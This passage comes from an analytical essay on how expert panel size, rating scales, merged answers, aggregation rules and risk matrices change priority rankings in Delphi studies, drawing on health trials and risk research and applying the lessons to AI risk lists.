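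From this, Yoshida and colleagues concluded that results stabilise at 45 to 55 experts. *Editor's view*, a later editorial on the method, puts the number at about 45. These figures depend on what counts as stable. Yoshida and colleagues set the threshold at 15 shared ideas out of 20, a choice they called arbitrary. A funder who could afford 20 projects would still pick five different ones on the advice of a typical panel of 55. The high rank correlation reflects the broad order of all 205 ideas, not which ones make the funder's top 20.

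The ranking from the full panel of 91 experts is also uncertain. If those experts were a random sample of the field, they would differ from the whole field about as much as a resampled panel of 90 differs from them. So about four of the published top 20 items probably wouldn't be in the top 20 if the whole field were surveyed.

Who took part affected the rankings more than these numbers suggest. The 53 experts based in high-income countries and the 38 based elsewhere shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. Researchers and non-researchers shared 10. Two small groups will always differ somewhat by chance, but Yoshida and colleagues thought the split by country income also reflected a real difference. One idea ranked fourth among experts in low- and middle-income countries but didn't make the overall top 20. All four groups ranked the same idea first, so a clear leader can stay first even when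 a different panel changes much of the ranking below it.

### Why no single number fits every list

The number of experts needed depends most on the size of the gap between items' ratings. With the average spread of ratings in the hospital safety study, the reversal formula gives about 10 experts for a gap of half a point at a 5% risk of reversal. For the average gap between neighbouring items in that study, it gives nearly 6,000 experts, but the field has only about 100 people. The recommended 8 to 23 experts can therefore be enough to separate the top of a list from the bottom, but far too few to separate sixth place from seventh.

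Experts with the same training may also differ less in how they compare two items, which is the statistical argument for letting them have smaller panels. But conveners often get this agreement by leaving out people who would have disagreed. A panel of fifteen machine-learning engineers may give a fairly precise estimate of what machine-learning engineers think, but a poor estimate of what lawyers and regulators think.

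When a panel mixes several groups, each group's share can matter more than the total number of experts. Suppose half the experts in a field are engineers, who on average rate item A 1.3 points above item B, and half are lawyers, who on average rate B 0.7 points above A. Overall, A leads by 0.3 points. If the gap between an expert's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a random panel needs about 60 people to keep the risk of ranking B above A to 5%. A panel with exactly half its members from each group needs only 30, because the balance between the groups no longer varies by chance.

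If 70% of the panel are lawyers, however, B leads by 0.1 on average, and a larger panel is only more likely to produce this wrong order. Six people from each group would be enough to show, with the same 5% risk, that the two groups rank the items in opposite orders. Separate lists for each group would show that disagreement, but each list needs enough people, so the total panel size rises with the number of groups.

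Manyara and colleagues also suggest resampling the answers while a study is running. Conveners could then see whether the results were settling and decide whether to stop recruiting or look for different kinds of experts.

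## Why can a change of scale change the order?

Adding experts makes each item's mean more precise, but all the experts still answer on the same form. Using a different form, or assigning different numbers to the same answers, can change the order of a list even if the panel is very large and nobody's opinion changes.

### Ties and ceilings

The mean rating from a small panel can take only a limited number of values. Ten experts who rate an item from 1 to 5 produce a total between 10 and 50, so 41 means are possible. With a three-point scale there are 21, and with a yes-or-no question 11. In practice, the means cover only part of the possible range, because conveners rarely include items that everyone thinks unimportant. In the hospital safety study by Akins and colleagues, 23 people answered from 1 to 4, and all 54 means fell in a range that allows only about 27 different values, so ties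 were unavoidable. A strict order would have required breaking those ties by something other than the ratings, such as the order of the questionnaire.

A scale also has a highest score, and all items beyond that point receive it. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of work by the engineers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes an oil-industry scale that gives its top score to any loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP, gets the same score as a loss of $25 million.

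Such a ceiling can reverse the order of two items as well as tie them. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, eight of ten experts would rate one item 10 and the other two would rate it 6, for a mean of 9.2, while all ten would rate a second item 9. On a five-point scale, 9 and 10 might both become 5, while 6 becomes 3. The first item then averages 4.6 and the second 5.0. The eight supporters can no longer rate the first item above the second, but the other two experts can still rate it lower, so a ceiling tends to lower the rank of items that divide the panel.

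### Merged answers

Conveners sometimes merge answers after a study ends, such as by reporting 4 and 5 together as "high priority". Suppose all ten experts give item E a 4, while six give item F a 5 and four give it a 3. F has the higher mean, 4.2 to 4.0. If the conveners then reduce the scale to three points, with 1 and 2 becoming 1, 3 becoming 2, and 4 and 5 becoming 3, E moves ahead, 3.0 to 2.6.

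F's only advantage came from the difference between a 5 and a 4, so merging those ratings removed it but kept F's disadvantage, which came from the difference between a 4 and a 3. Merging 3 with 4 and leaving 5 separate would have the opposite effect, and F would lead by 2.6 to 2.0. Both versions have three answers, so the order here depends on which ratings are merged, not on the number of answers.

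This arithmetic assumes that an expert who chooses 4 or 5 on the longer scale would choose "high" on the shorter one, but people may not answer that consistently.

### Unequal distances between answers

Suppose six experts rate item G a 5 and the other four rate it a 2. Its mean is 3.8, so it ranks below item E, which all ten experts rated a 4. That comparison treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to every other step. If the scale measures how much harm a risk would do, the top step may be far larger than the rest. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists doubling (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) as one way to number five levels, and a severity scale could easily have tenfold steps.

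| Values of the five answers | E (ten 4s) | G (six 5s, four 2s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,004 |

If each level is worth ten times the one below, G scores six times as high as E. G scores higher than E with any fixed multiple above about 1.2.

Tenfold steps also have a drawback, because the most alarmed experts almost entirely determine the average. One 5 and nine 1s would average 1,000.9, just ahead of ten 4s. If the steps are tenfold, averaging the plain numbers from 1 to 5 gives the same order as comparing geometric means (the tenth root of the ten estimates multiplied together), which are 1,000 for E and about 630 for G. The ratings can't show whether the worried experts are right, so the choice of method depends on the regulator's judgment. A regulator who thinks the six worried experts may well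 be right about a catastrophe has reason to average the estimated harms, while one who suspects that a few people always overestimate has reason to use the plain numbers.

### Four aggregation rules on the same answers

How conveners combine the answers can affect the order as much as the rating scale does. The table adds item H, which nine experts rate highly and one gives the lowest possible rating.

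| Item | Answers | Mean | Median | Share of 5s | Share of 4s and 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | ten 4s | 4.0 | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| F | six 5s, four 3s | 4.2 | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| G | six 5s, four 2s | 3.8 | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| H | four 5s, five 4s, one 1 | 4.1 | 4 | 40% | 90% |

E ranks first by the share of 4s and 5s but last by the share of 5s alone. A funder who wants projects with enthusiastic backers could reasonably rank by the share of 5s, and a regulator who wants measures that few experts would oppose could just as reasonably rank by the share of 4s and 5s. They would get nearly opposite lists from the same answers.

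When an odd number of experts answer, the middle answer stays in the middle whatever numbers an analyst attaches to the scale, so changing the numbers can't change the order of the medians. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends the median for this reason.

But the median also discards much of the information in the ratings. F and G tie at 5, although four experts rated F higher than anyone in that group rated G. The median can also change sharply when a panel is divided. If two of the six experts who gave G a 5 had given it a 2, its median would have dropped from 5 to 2, while its mean would have dropped only from 3.8 to 3.2. Using medians for ordinal data, as is usually advised, therefore protects a ranking against changes in the scale's numbers but can make it more sensitive to the choice of experts.

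### When an order survives every relabelling

Unequal distances, merged answers and ceilings all change the size of the steps between neighbouring answers. Merging two answers reduces the step between them to zero, and a ceiling reduces every step above it to zero. A single condition is therefore enough to identify the pairs of items whose order none of these changes can reverse.

For each level *k*, let S_k be the share of experts who rated an item *k* or higher. One item has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its S_k is at least as large at every level and larger at one or more. The dominant item has the higher mean however the levels are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. If neither item dominates and their shares are not identical, some order-preserving numberings give one item the higher mean and some give the other the higher mean.

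To see why, give the five answers any increasing values from v₁ to v₅. Every expert contributes at least v₁ to the mean. Those who answered 2 or higher add a further v₂ − v₁, those who answered 3 or higher add v₃ − v₂ on top of that, and so on. The mean is therefore

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)S₄ + (v₅ − v₄)S₅.

The first item's mean minus the second's is a sum with one term for each step on the scale. Each term is the size of the step multiplied by the difference between the two items' shares of ratings at or above that level. All steps are positive, so if none of the differences in shares is negative and at least one is positive, the first item has the higher mean whatever the step sizes. But if even one difference is negative, an analyst can reverse the order by making that step large enough to outweigh the others.

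All ten experts gave E at least a 4, and six gave G a 5, so E's lead over G is

0.4(v₃ − v₂) + 0.4(v₄ − v₃) − 0.6(v₅ − v₄).

With equal steps this is 0.2. G leads if the top step is more than a third larger than the other two. Of the six pairs in the table, only F and G have a secure order, because F is not behind G under any of the four rules, though three of them produce a tie.

The formula also gives a rough measure of how fragile a lead is. This is the sum of the differences at the levels where the leading item is ahead, divided by the sum at the levels where it is behind. For E over G the ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so a relabelling can reverse the order only if its largest step is more than 1.33 times its smallest. For F over E the ratio is 1.5.

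Merging can still turn a dominant item's lead into a tie, as it did with items C and D in the first section. With only ten experts, one changed answer can also create or remove dominance, so an item that dominates in the panel may not dominate in the wider field.

### What the answers leave out

Two experts who both tick 5 may not feel equally strongly. So even when dominance settles the order of two items' ratings, the experts' underlying views may put the items in a different order. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016) argues that this problem makes it almost impossible to tell which of two groups is happier on average from survey answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

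In one of their examples, the first group's answers are 20% very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. The second group's are 28%, 53% and 19%, so it dominates the first. Bond and Lang assumed that happiness varies continuously and follows a normal curve in each group, with the boundaries between answers at 0 and 1. The second group then has a higher mean, 0.60 against 0.50, but also a larger standard deviation, 0.68 against 0.59. Because of this wider spread, its unhappiest members are less happy than those of the first group.

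That tail is enough to reverse the result. Replacing each person's happiness X with −e^(−cX) keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the unhappy end of the scale. Once c exceeds about 1.75, the first group has the higher mean. Bond and Lang proved that a transformation of this kind can reverse the order of the means whenever two normal curves have different spreads, and that in large samples the estimated spreads will almost never be equal. In the journal version of *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible.

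They note that the argument applies to any continuous quantity that people report using a few ordered answers, which would include the importance of an AI risk. But the order can be reversible in principle without a reversal being likely. A reversal is most plausible for severity, because catastrophes can be thousands of times worse than ordinary accidents, so it is realistic to space the top answers much further apart. For a vaguer quantity such as "priority", it is hard to say what would make one spacing more accurate than another.

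There is little direct evidence about how people space their answers on a scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tested one type of wellbeing scale and could not establish exactly how people's use of it differs from even spacing. It recommends that analysts routinely report whether their results hold when the answers are spaced differently but kept in the same order.

The same problem occurs in psychology. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for rating scales of this sort. Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the answers as ordinary numbers. The paper showed that this can produce a difference where there is none, miss a real one, or put two means in the wrong order, even when several ratings are averaged.

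Instead they recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that opinions follow a normal curve and estimates the points on the curve that separate one answer from the next. This model can rank items in a different order than their means do. Kruschke's blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), gives the example of two films whose order under a t test, the standard comparison of two means, is reversed under ordered probit. Ordered probit fitted the ratings much better. A reader of the blog objected that one film had about ten times as many ratings as the other, so the result for the film with fewer ratings depended more on the model's starting assumptions.

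Bond and Lang's criticism also applies to ordered probit, because assuming a normal curve is itself a choice of scale. In their extreme example, 45% of one group are very happy and 55% not too happy, while 45% of another are pretty happy and 55% not too happy. The first group looks happier, but ordered probit estimates its mean as minus infinity, because a normal curve can leave the middle answer empty only if its spread is infinite, and more than half the group chose the lowest answer. An expert panel split between 5s and 1s could produce a similar result. It is useful to know that plain means and ordered probit give the same order, but when they disagree, better fit alone does not prove which order is right.

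### When plain means are good enough

Many researchers still average ordinal ratings, with some justification. Studies going back to the 1930s have found that standard tests based on means work well on ratings and other non-normal data. These findings support the tests, but a test can have exactly the right error rate even when the order of the two means it compares depends on the numbers assigned to the rating categories.

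A better defence of numbering the answers 0, 1 and 2 is that the results almost always agree with those from models for ordered data, as colleagues told Bond and Lang several times. Bond and Lang found this unsurprising, because the usual model for ordered data assumes that two groups differ only in their average and not in their spread.

Many pairs of items do differ mainly in that way. For example, H has a mean of 4.1, while an item that gets three 4s, four 3s and three 2s has a mean of 3.0. H is behind at only one level, because one expert gave it a 1. The fragility ratio is 12, so the order would reverse only if the step from 1 to 2 were more than twelve times as large as each of the other steps.

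The mean is least reliable for comparing a divisive item with one that most experts rate moderately high, as with F and E. Such pairs are probably common near the top of a priority list, where many means are close together and many ratings are at or near the scale's maximum. This matters because readers usually care most about the top of the list.

### Multiplied scales

Some lists combine ratings on two questions, such as how severe a risk is and how likely it is. Multiplying the ratings resembles calculating expected harm as probability times harm, but multiplication requires a true zero, which an ordinal scale lacks.

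Suppose items are ranked by the product of their mean ratings on two scales from 1 to 5. An item with means of 4.75 and 2.75 ranks above one with 3.6 on both, by 13.06 to 12.96. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 lowers every mean by one, and the second item then ranks higher, by 6.76 to 6.56. The order reverses because subtracting 1 from each of an item's means, a and b, lowers their product by a + b − 1, so the product falls more for an item whose means have a larger sum. Rankings based on the "promise" score of O'Brien and colleagues, which is also a product of two mean ratings, could reverse in the same way.

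Starting the scale at 0 also means, as Krisper points out, that an item that gets a 0 on one question scores 0 overall, however high it scores on the other. A risk rated lowest for likelihood would then rank at the bottom even if it could kill millions.

When ratings are added, the number a scale starts from doesn't affect the order, because subtracting one from every answer lowers every total equally. But addition treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other, and it can give a different order from multiplication. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* compares two biological agents whose scores tie when added. Multiplying the scores ranks the second agent as riskier, while a purely verbal rating ranks the first as the greater threat.

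Adding the levels is correct when each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase in harm or probability, because it is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying harm and probability. For example, a risk rated 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood totals 6, and a risk rated 2 for severity and 3 for likelihood totals 5, so the first has ten times the expected harm. Multiplying the levels would wrongly rank the second risk higher, by 6 to 5.

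Reversing the direction of the scale can also change the order. Some organisations use 1 for the worst answer instead of the best. The first of those two risks then scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second 4 × 3 = 12. Since lower scores are now worse, the first risk moves ahead. JPT reports that 5 of 30 petroleum papers used descending scores and the rest used ascending ones. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes a drilling example in which reversing the scale changed whether severe losses took priority over blowout prevention.

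Analysts must also choose whether to multiply the two answers about a risk before or after averaging across experts. If one expert answers 5 and 1 and another answers 1 and 5, both means are 3 and their product is 9. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 5 and 5, for a mean of 5. If both experts answer 3 and 3, the result is 9 by either method. Multiplying first keeps each expert's two answers together, but it works only when the same people answer both questions.

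### Cox's case against risk matrices

Organisations often use a risk matrix to turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority. The matrix is a grid with one rating along each side, and the colour of each cell shows the priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. These matrices put very different risks in the same category, and they sometimes give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

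Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second would rate higher for severity, so it would be a high risk and the first only a medium one. Over a week, however, the first leak releases 52.5 pounds of fuel, compared with ten from the second.

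No choice of colours for a risk matrix can remove such errors completely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if risk is frequency times severity, all hazards with the same risk lie on a curve, while the matrix's cells have straight edges. The curve cuts through cells, so some hazards in one cell are riskier than some in the next cell up.

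Cox therefore set three conditions that a matrix should still meet. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small increase in both ratings must not move a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks must share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. With three colours, a 3×3 matrix can meet these conditions in only one way. The cell with the highest ratings on both scales is red, the whole lowest row and lowest column are green, and the rest is yellow. JPT reports that most of the 30 petroleum papers assigned colours inconsistently.

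The result depends on severity having a fixed maximum. If the top category is "catastrophic" with no upper limit, the least likely catastrophes can be riskier than some hazards in the red corner, so no colouring is safe.

Cox's most serious criticism was that a matrix can be worse than picking at random when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, each scale splits into low and high at 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales counts as low on both and gets low priority, though its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 gets medium priority, though its risk is 0.065. In this example, every medium-priority hazard is less risky than every low-priority one.

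Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested that charge on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Rarer infections were generally more severe, with a correlation of −0.81, which was the situation Cox had warned about. The matrix still separated the risks correctly. The Epstein–Barr virus, in the medium category, had an estimated risk of 90, while nothing in the low category exceeded 3. However, risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

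Vatanpour and colleagues found the error Cox described only after adding invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 on the same curve was rated low. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices but not let them drive decisions. Their test somewhat favoured the matrix, because the matrix and the "true" risks relied on the same severity judgments.

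Practitioners defend matrices on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the ratings themselves, and that they make priority-setting somewhat more consistent. Talbot also objects that critics study badly defined matrices without the information people put into them.

*Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) provides evidence against the claim about consistency. Assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards in public leisure activities, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews. If AI experts disagree for similar reasons, another Delphi round may not bring them much closer.

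Krisper would replace matrices with expert estimates of probability and harm, given as ranges in real units. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but fills it from probabilistic forecasts, so that others can later check the warnings. Both proposals would remove the arbitrary numbering. They also demand more from the experts, and for risks that have never happened, a probability that looks precise may be no better informed than a rating of "unlikely".

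Conveners who keep severity and likelihood as separate ordinal ratings can still order many pairs of risks without choosing a formula to combine them. If each risk has one agreed rating on each scale, a risk that rates higher on one scale and at least as high on the other cannot rank below the other risk under any sensible rule. If ratings were spread evenly over two five-point scales and unrelated to each other, this comparison would order 64% of pairs. Another 4% would have identical ratings, and the order of the remaining 32% would depend on how much weight severity gets against likelihood. The share of pairs ordered this way rises when severe risks also tend to be likely, and it falls to zero when every more severe risk is less likely.

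## What happened when researchers put the same items on different scales?

The reversals in the previous section came from invented answers. How often they happen in practice depends on how people use the scales. The best evidence comes from health researchers who had people rate the same items on different scales. Such experiments can show whether the order of the items changes, whether different items pass a consensus threshold, and whether people repeat their own answers. So far, the scale has had the most effect on which items pass the threshold. It has affected the order less, though more than the overall correlations suggest.

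### One group of patients, three scales

Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked people awaiting a knee replacement at five German hospitals to judge 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or climbing stairs. The 87 patients who finished the study judged every goal on three scales, with the scales and goals in random order, and did so again two days to two weeks later. They saw no feedback, so this was not a Delphi study. But the same people used all three scales, so differences in who answered can't explain the results.

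The three-point scale offered "main goal", "secondary goal" and "no goal". The five-point scale ran from "very important" down to "I do not expect this" and "this does not apply to me", though the last two are not really degrees of importance. The nine-point scale labelled 7, 8 and 9 as important. Lange and colleagues treated "very important" and 7 to 9 as equivalent to "main goal".

Ranking the goals by the share of patients who gave one of those answers produced similar orders on all three scales. Sex life always came last, and the same four goals always filled the bottom four places. Rank correlations between two scales in the same survey ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Repeating the same scale gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, so part of the reordering would have happened even if the scale had not changed.

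The four unpopular goals inflate these correlations. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.58 and 0.89 across different scales, and between 0.81 and 0.93 when the same scale is repeated. The correlations for the other 15 goals are a better guide to an AI priority list, where few items are clearly unimportant.

The results for muscle strength show that some of the changes were more than chance. It ranked 14th on the five-point scale in both surveys, but 8th and joint 6th on the nine-point scale. Many patients apparently thought it was important but not very important. A rating of 7 counted in its favour on the nine-point scale, but "somewhat important" did not on the five-point scale.

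### The scale and the pass mark

The choice of scale affected how many goals reached consensus much more than which goals ranked near the top. With a threshold of 75% of patients, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale in the first survey, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. At 90%, the numbers were 4, 0 and 11. At the 75% threshold, all six goals that passed on the five-point scale also passed on the three-point scale, and all 14 that passed on the three-point scale also passed on the nine-point scale.

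Two randomised trials with real Delphi panels found equally large effects, but in opposite directions. Both were part of projects to choose a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every clinical trial on a condition should measure. In *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 57 panelists to rate 58 outcomes for skin damage caused by incontinence on either a three-point or a nine-point scale. The 28 panelists using the three-point scale rated 13 outcomes as critical, and the 29 using the nine-point scale rated 24.

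Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, compared five-point and nine-point scales in a three-round Delphi study of pelvic pain with 205 participants. This time, fewer outcomes reached consensus on the nine-point scale. In the first round, 29 of 53 outcomes did so, compared with 41 on the five-point scale.

Much of the contradiction disappears once the pass mark is expressed as a share of the available answers.

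| Study | Scale | Answers that counted as a pass | Items that reached consensus in the first round or survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | 3 points | 1 of 3 | 14 of 19 |
| Lange and colleagues | 5 points | 1 of 5 | 6 of 19 |
| Lange and colleagues | 9 points | 3 of 9 | 15 of 19 |
| De Meyer and colleagues | 3 points | 1 of 3 | 13 of 58 |
| De Meyer and colleagues | 9 points | 3 of 9 | 24 of 58 |
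| Remus and colleagues | 5 points | 2 of 5 | 41 of 53 |
| Remus and colleagues | 9 points | 3 of 9 | 29 of 53 |

The five-point scale was the strictest when only its top answer counted and the most lenient when its top two did. These trials therefore don't support a general claim that five-point scales produce more or less consensus than other scales.

The share of answer options that count as critical doesn't fully explain the differences between scales. De Meyer and colleagues got very different results from a three-point and a nine-point form, although that share was the same on both (one in three and three in nine). Wording may account for the rest. According to *Core Outcome Set in incontinence-associated dermatitis Research (CONSIDER)*, the Delphi study that contained this trial, the top answer on the three-point form was "critical, should be included". The nine-point form had labels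 only at its two ends, so a panelist could choose 7 without calling the outcome critical.

Labels may have mattered in the pelvic pain study too. Its middle answer meant "unsure", which some participants found confusing. Remus and colleagues suggest that this pushed people to the answers on either side. A rating one step above the middle counted as important on the five-point scale (a 4) but not on the nine-point scale (a 6).

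By the end of the third round, the five-point group had kept 24 outcomes and the nine-point group 11, with 10 in common. Some of that gap came from the Delphi process, since each group saw only its own percentages and stopped rating the outcomes it had rejected. A meeting of 11 people then chose five outcomes from the merged list. The five-point group had kept all five and the nine-point group four, which Remus and colleagues count in favour of the five-point scale. But the five-point group had kept 24 of the 25 outcomes on the merged list, so five drawn at random would all have come from its list 80% of the time. The nine-point group's list was less than half as long and still contained four of the final five, so it arguably narrowed the options better.

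### What the trials can show about order

The CONSIDER table of first-round ratings yields a rank correlation of about 0.86 between the two randomised groups across all 58 outcomes, but the groups shared only two of their top five. Pustules ranked joint 36th on the three-point scale and joint 18th on the nine-point scale.

Some of these differences must be due to chance, because different people used the two scales. The ten highest shares in the three-point group range only from 75% to 85%, and each has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so two groups of this size using the same scale could easily have disagreed about the top five items. A trial with two groups on each scale would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone, but none of these trials did this.

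The project kept only the outcomes that passed in both groups. All 13 that passed on the stricter three-point scale were also among the 24 that passed on the nine-point scale, so the project kept those 13.

### Whether people repeat their answers

Only the knee study gave people the same questions twice without feedback. Patients gave exactly the same answer 88% of the time on the three-point scale, 75% on the five-point scale and 68% on the nine-point scale. But the nine-point scale had the highest weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, at 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the three-point scale and 0.47 for the five-point scale.

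Exact agreement counts a move from 8 to 9 as a disagreement, just like a move from 1 to 9. The version of kappa in this study weights each change by the square of its size, so small moves lower it only slightly. When Lange and colleagues merged the same nine-point answers into three categories, exact agreement rose to 91%, but kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.58. After the merger, 88% of first-survey answers fell into a single category, so most of the agreement could have been due to chance.

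Lange and colleagues reasonably declined to say which scale was most reliable. They still preferred the three-point scale because "main goal" had a definite meaning, namely that the patient would consider the operation a failure if it did not achieve that goal.

Small shifts in ratings affect a ranked list less than the exact-agreement figures suggest, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. On a small panel, though, a single shift may still change an item's rank.

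### Rating against ranking

A larger change is to ask people to rank items instead of rating them. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, tested this with 36 patients and clinicians in Quebec, who had proposed 41 ways to improve the organisation of heart care. After the opening round, a randomly chosen half of the panelists rated each item from 1 to 7, while the other half ranked the items within nine thematic lists of three to seven items. The two groups stayed separate through the final round.

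Each group ended with 16 items, 11 of which appeared on both lists. The top six items were the same in both groups, but in a different order. Personal information about one's own heart health came sixth in the rating group and second in the ranking group, while a shared medical record came third in the rating group and sixth in the ranking group. Each group's seventh item was missing from the other group's final 16.

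Del Grande and Kaczorowski report agreement of 0.81 between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers only the 11 shared items, so it leaves out the ten items on which the groups differed most.

Dividing the items into thematic lists probably caused some of the differences. A panelist who rates can give every item in a strong theme a 7, but a panelist who ranks must put one of those items last, and must put an item first even in a weak theme. Two proposals to add specialists to the clinic team, for nutrition and for weight management, reached the final list only in the ranking group. An AI study that ranked risks within categories such as misuse or labour could have the same problem, because a middling risk could reach the final list if the other risks in its category were weaker.

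Chance, rather than the scale, could again explain the results, since only 17 people in the rating group and 13 in the ranking group finished. The newborn health survey by Yoshida and colleagues showed that panels this small can differ considerably even when everyone uses the same form. Del Grande and Kaczorowski also cite psychological research on personal values, in which rating and ranking gave similar average orders but rating was worse at separating moderately important items.

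Ranking took more effort than rating. On a seven-point scale of ease, the median was 4 for ranking and 6 for rating. The last questionnaire took an average of 21 minutes for ranking and 12 for rating, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second round, 47% of those ranking gave reasons for their answers, compared with 78% of those rating. This is a serious drawback in a Delphi study, because the other experts learn from those reasons.

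Del Grande and Kaczorowski recommend rating unless the conveners particularly want to avoid a ceiling. AI priority lists often hit that ceiling because experts rate so many items as important. One compromise is to have the panel rate the long list and then rank only the highest-rated items.

### AI policy proposals on two scales

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used two scales to measure views on AI policy. It was a single-round survey of the US public, not a Delphi study or an expert survey. After reading short scenarios about generative AI harming the news media, 86 people rated proposals such as "Schools should educate people on the harms of AI". They rated their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and its priority as low, medium or high.

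The 228 proposals formed ten lists, one for each type of harm. Each participant saw 14 proposals from each of three lists, so each proposal had about 16 raters. Barnett and colleagues ranked the proposals by mean priority and also reported mean agreement, so readers can compare that ranking with one based on agreement.

The rank correlation between the two measures ranges from 0.67 to 0.94 across the ten lists, with a median of 0.84. The same proposal ranked first on both measures in seven lists, but on average only three of the top five proposals were the same.

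Some proposals ranked very differently by priority and by agreement. In the list on fake news, a proposal that news publishers strengthen the human element in journalism came 21st of 22 by priority but 8th by agreement. In the list on bias, limiting the use of AI in journalism came 5th by priority and 16th by agreement. People disagreed sharply about that limit. Its agreement ratings had a standard deviation of 2.22, compared with an average standard deviation of 1.5. Two-thirds of all agreement ratings were 6 or 7, so a few strong objectors could lower a proposal's rank considerably.

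These differences cannot be attributed to the scales alone, because the questions also differed. Someone can fully agree that publishers should do something and still think it can wait. Similarly, the severity of an AI risk is separate from concern about it. However, the same people answered both questions together, which probably made the rankings more alike than separate surveys would have.

Many of the proposals were also too close to tell apart on either scale. In the list on unemployment, the top five had mean priorities between 2.25 and 2.33, each with a standard error of roughly 0.2.

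### What carries over to AI risks

The finding about thresholds should apply almost unchanged to AI studies. If a study calls a risk a consensus priority when 75% of experts answer 4 or 5, counting only the 5s will shorten the list, whatever the subject. Conveners should choose the scale and the consensus threshold together, before they see any answers.

The findings about order are harder to apply to AI governance. Patients awaiting surgery know what knee pain is like, and clinicians have seen how clinics work. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so two experts who both rate its severity as 9 may be imagining harms that differ a thousandfold. None of these experiments tested how people use a scale to rate something nobody has experienced. Lange and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their results apply to experts.

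Repeatable answers would also be weaker evidence in Delphi studies of AI governance. A patient who gives the same answer two weeks later probably wants that result from the operation. An expert who twice rates the severity of losing control over AI as 5 has shown a settled opinion, but that opinion may rest on an argument that no event has yet tested.

### How fine a scale is worth using

A scale with more points lets experts express smaller differences, which should reduce ties and rounding. Remus and colleagues summarise older experiments with conflicting results on the best number of points. In one, nine-point scales were the most reliable. In another, five points worked best and ten or more did worse. In others, reliability rose up to five points and then barely changed. When people marked their judgments on a plain line, they effectively used about five levels.

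A rough calculation also suggests that adding points to a scale soon brings smaller gains in precision. Rounding an opinion to the nearest point adds about one-twelfth of the squared step size to the variance of the ratings. In the AI security workshop, where participants used a scale from 1 to 5, the average standard deviation was 0.89. Halving the steps, which turns five answers into nine, would lower the variance by about 8%. Twelve experts with nine answers would then be about as precise as thirteen with five, or seventeen with three answers over the same range. This assumes that experts hold opinions finer than the scale and that the top of the scale doesn't limit their ratings.

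In a study of knee patients, the most common answer made up 79% of answers on the three-point scale and 65% on the five-point scale, but still 64% on the nine-point scale. Most patients who wanted the top rating chose it regardless of how many lower options there were.

Extra answer options can also make a scale harder to use. In the pelvic pain study, 51% of those who commented found the nine-point scale easy to use, compared with 64% for the five-point scale, partly because some had to scroll sideways to see all nine answers. Dropout was 39% with nine points and 32% with five. That difference could be due to chance, but if it were real, losing those panelists would reduce precision more than the finer scale increased it.

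Five to seven labelled answers therefore seem a sensible default for rating importance. For rating the severity of AI risks, defining each answer, for example as a range of deaths or financial losses, would help more than adding answers. Experts might still be badly wrong about which range applies, but the conveners would know that two experts who gave the same answer meant a similar amount of harm.

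## Which statistical checks show whether a ranking is stable?

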